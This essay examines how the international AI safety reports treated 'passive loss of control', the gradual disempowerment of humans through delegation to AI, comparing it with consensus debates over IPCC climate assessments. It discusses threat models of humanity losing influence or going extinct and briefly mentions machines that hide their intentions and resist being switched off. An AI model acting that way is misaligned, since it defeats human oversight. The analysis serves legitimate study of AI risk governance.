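The 2025 Report says in its paragraph on passive loss of control that competitive pressures "can" lead companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. Kulveit and colleagues go further, writing that people who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The difference matters because a cautious country can hold back and see what happens elsewhere if competition only sometimes pushes people to delegate, but not if competition always removes those who hold back.

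A group looking for a sentence that everybody could accept would probably choose "can". But the drafters could also attribute a claim to "some experts", which let them include views that many contributors rejected. They did this with the view that loss of control could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They could have reported in the same way that some researchers expect competition to make delegation irreversible. So the need for agreement is not enough to explain why that claim is missing, and perhaps nobody proposed it.

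Some of the collective wording is quite forceful. The Interim Report concludes that the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm, implies an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. Bengio could also write under his own name, and in a note added to the 2025 Report he described test results from OpenAI's new o3 model, including a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He could have used such a note to draw attention to passive loss of control, but this one was about developments after the writing had ended.

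### Lessons from climate assessments

Researchers have argued for years about whether consensus makes scientific assessments too cautious. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention toward expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. They wrote that once the basic science was credible, governments needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus.

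Oppenheimer and colleagues' main example, which Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes at length, is the IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers. It projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would start to flow much faster into the sea, because the available models could not represent the process. The West Antarctic sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The previous assessment had estimated its possible contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention it. Oppenheimer and colleagues took this omission to reflect a lack of consensus.

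Solomon, Alley and colleagues objected in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), that this account was misleading in several respects. They disputed that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk, and pointed out that the summary described the uncertainty in words. Oppenheimer and colleagues replied in their *Response* (2008) that people quote the number in a prominent table and often ignore the qualification in the text. Both sides agreed that the text contained a caveat but disagreed about whether that was enough, which depends partly on how people read official summaries.

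The AI reports give no figure for loss of control that readers could focus on, but readers may still focus on the scenario described most fully. The sea-level case also resembles passive loss of control in that experts knew about a potentially important process but had no good model of it. The IPCC left that process out of its main range, and the 2025 Report described passive loss of control only briefly.

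Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Climate change prediction* that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and demands more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. For example, the IPCC's 2001 assessment had predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. None of the IPCC's projections had accounted for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

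The pattern has exceptions. The IPCC's first assessment predicted more warming than occurred, and its later statements on hurricanes were slightly stronger than those in a separate expert review. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that several factors could explain the underestimates. Michael Oppenheimer is an author of both their paper and the earlier criticism, so the two are not fully independent. Professional restraint, if it is the cause, would also affect a scientist writing alone, so their findings are only indirect evidence about the effect of consensus.

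A bias towards less dramatic conclusions is also a poor explanation for why the reports gave passive loss of control less space than active loss of control. Agencies that gradually stop checking their software make a much less dramatic story than machines that hide their intentions and resist being switched off, so such a bias would have had the opposite effect.

Hulme describes the main argument for consensus as an appeal to authority. Science is supposed to lead people with the same evidence to the same conclusion, so visible disagreement could suggest that the experts had not worked hard enough to resolve it. Critics reply that official minority opinions can increase trust by showing that the process was fair. The IPCC allows minority reports on its summaries, but its members rarely use them. Hulme adds that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how the IPCC reaches consensus,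 and that observers disagree about whether the result is the lowest common denominator or the full range of expert opinion.

Hulme also sets out three conditions, proposed by the philosopher Boaz Miller, under which a consensus is a sign of knowledge. The group should share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence should appear to converge, and the group should be socially diverse. The group behind the AI reports comes closest to meeting the last condition, with members from 30 countries. It could hardly meet the other two on slow failure, where the evidence includes an experiment on pilots, an economic model of wages and an analogy with oil states. Few researchers are trained to weigh such different kinds of evidence against one another. The only consensus the group could honestly have reached was that the question was open, which is close to the 2025 Report's remark that passive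 scenarios have received "particularly limited study".

Other procedures would treat a minority view differently. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes letting an advisory council amend a UN panel's text by a two-thirds majority for each change. The council would aim for consensus on the final report, but could approve it by the same majority if necessary. The proposal also provides for notes of dissenting opinions. Voting would do little to help an idea that only a few experts take seriously, and might make it easier to remove. A printed dissent would help more if the writers, and not only the national nominees, had the right to publish one.

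### Policy neutrality and institutions

The rules forbid policy recommendations, which might have discouraged the drafters from discussing slow failure, since it is largely about institutions. One sentence in the 2025 Report's executive summary supports this idea. It says the report does not discuss how different approaches to regulation might affect how fast people develop and adopt general-purpose AI. Passive loss of control begins with adoption, and rules on staffing, audits and liability could determine how far it goes.

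Although the rules ban giving advice, they allow writers to describe institutions, and they include an instruction to consider socio-economic evidence. The labour section of the 2025 Report discusses how preferences and regulation could slow automation, and the executive summary refers to methods that regulators can require. The drafters could not tell a benefits agency to keep trained staff, but they could have reported how many agencies do.

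Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what share of widely consumed culture comes mainly from people. They also suggest reporting AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital. A neutral report could list these as gaps in the evidence without recommending a policy.

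A simpler explanation for the lack of such a list is that the drafters chose to concentrate on the technical side of AI and had few data on institutional dependence to summarise. Seoighe's request for more on social effects and regulation was partly an objection to that scope.

### Waiting for a warning

One of the main ideas in the 2025 Report is the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The report explains it mainly with risks that "emerge in leaps". Its example is students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report argues that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage after the fact. It also describes early warning systems that trigger safety measures when new evidence of a risk appears.

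A slow process might never produce such a trigger. Suppose a government tracks the share of its offices that could work for a week without AI, and the share falls from 100% by four percentage points a year. After 25 years, no office could work for a week without AI, yet an alarm that responds to a fall of ten points in any one year would not have gone off. An alarm set at 70% would go off in the eighth year. The government could catch the decline only if it had chosen the right thing to measure and a level at which to act.

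Other signs could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy and the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. During the relative stage, growth could be rapid, crime low and public services efficient, so a government that watched for falling living standards would see no problem.

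The 2025 Report's account of the dilemma leaves some room for slow failure, since it acknowledges that policymakers with incomplete evidence cannot be sure whether a risk "has already emerged". That fits slow failure better than the example about students does. A slow risk also gives people more time to respond, so by the report's reasoning it should be easier to manage once somebody notices it.

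This emphasis has little to do with the consensus format. AI capabilities were improving quickly at the time, and it was reasonable to worry about sudden risks. A single author with the same interests could have framed the dilemma the same way.

### What the idea gained, and who could read about it

Passive loss of control also benefited from being in the reports. Before 2025 it had several descriptions but no common name. The 2025 Report gave it one and showed it in a diagram as a branch beside the better-known active form. Later writers could then refer to it briefly, even to set it aside, as Uuk and colleagues did in their 2026 review.

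The idea also gained standing. A civil servant who wants to raise it can now cite the 2025 Report, written by 96 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, and doesn't have to begin by defending an online essay. This helps even though the report's disclaimer states that the text does not represent the views of any government. A researcher applying for a grant can similarly cite the remark about limited study.

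The executive summary covers loss of control but does not mention that it could happen passively, so people who read only the summary missed this discussion. The summary is also the part that the UK government published in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Oppenheimer and colleagues had complained of the same problem at the IPCC, where caveats in the full chapters became cryptic or vanished in the summaries.

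The idea of passive loss of control reached some readers outside research. The House of Lords Library described it in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. But reading past the summary is part of a parliamentary library's job, so the briefing is better evidence that the idea was available to lawmakers than that it was widely known.

### A paper with six authors

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in the same week as the 2025 Report, but its six authors had to agree only with one another. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore follow their causal argument to its conclusion that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and plausibly end in extinction. They could also state that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. The 2025 Report makes none of these claims, which lack the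 broad agreement that the Report required. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, for example, the philosopher Petr Jedlička accepts that such scenarios make a useful contribution, but calls them essentially technologically deterministic and considers them unlikely to unfold as described.

Jedlička mainly objects that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, form movements and fight back, and that their expectations could change events long before the technology did. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. This explains how resistance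 could fail but doesn't show that it would. If Jedlička is right about the importance of expectations, an official warning could help provoke the resistance he predicts, and a report backed by 30 countries is better placed to do that than a paper by six researchers.

The small group's paper is close to what Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested for climate science, which was short reports on particular dangers by smaller, perhaps competing, groups of experts. A broad assessment could then describe where the groups disagree. This would have been difficult for slow failure in January 2025, since the most detailed argument appeared only after the drafters had finished.

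### The same rules with different results

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report followed the same written procedure, but only the second named passive loss of control. The 2026 edition, under the same Chair, moved the term to a footnote. The Singapore Consensus of July 2026, also written by a large group, kept the passive form in its definition. So collective authorship doesn't by itself exclude the idea, and the format cannot explain why the treatment of passive loss of control changed so much between texts. Changes in scope, time and contributors are more likely reasons.

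The format better explains what stayed the same than what changed. Both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report gave slow loss of control about a paragraph, in line with the small amount of research on it, and the 2025 Report cited the greater attention to active loss of control as its reason for turning to that topic. This is the effect that the published texts support best. The division into chapters probably also contributed, though the same rules would have allowed a different outline. The ban on policy advice explains why the reports recommend no limits on delegation, but not why they contain so little about how institutions use AI.

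The final text does not show whether the search for acceptable wording weakened the argument, because deleted sentences leave no trace. An early draft might have explained why people could not take their decisions back, and a reviewer might have called the explanation speculative. It is just as possible that the paragraph was always 120 words long and nobody on the panel commented on it. The effect of the companies that reviewed the 2025 Report is equally uncertain. Nobody outside the project can tell what happened without the drafts and review comments.
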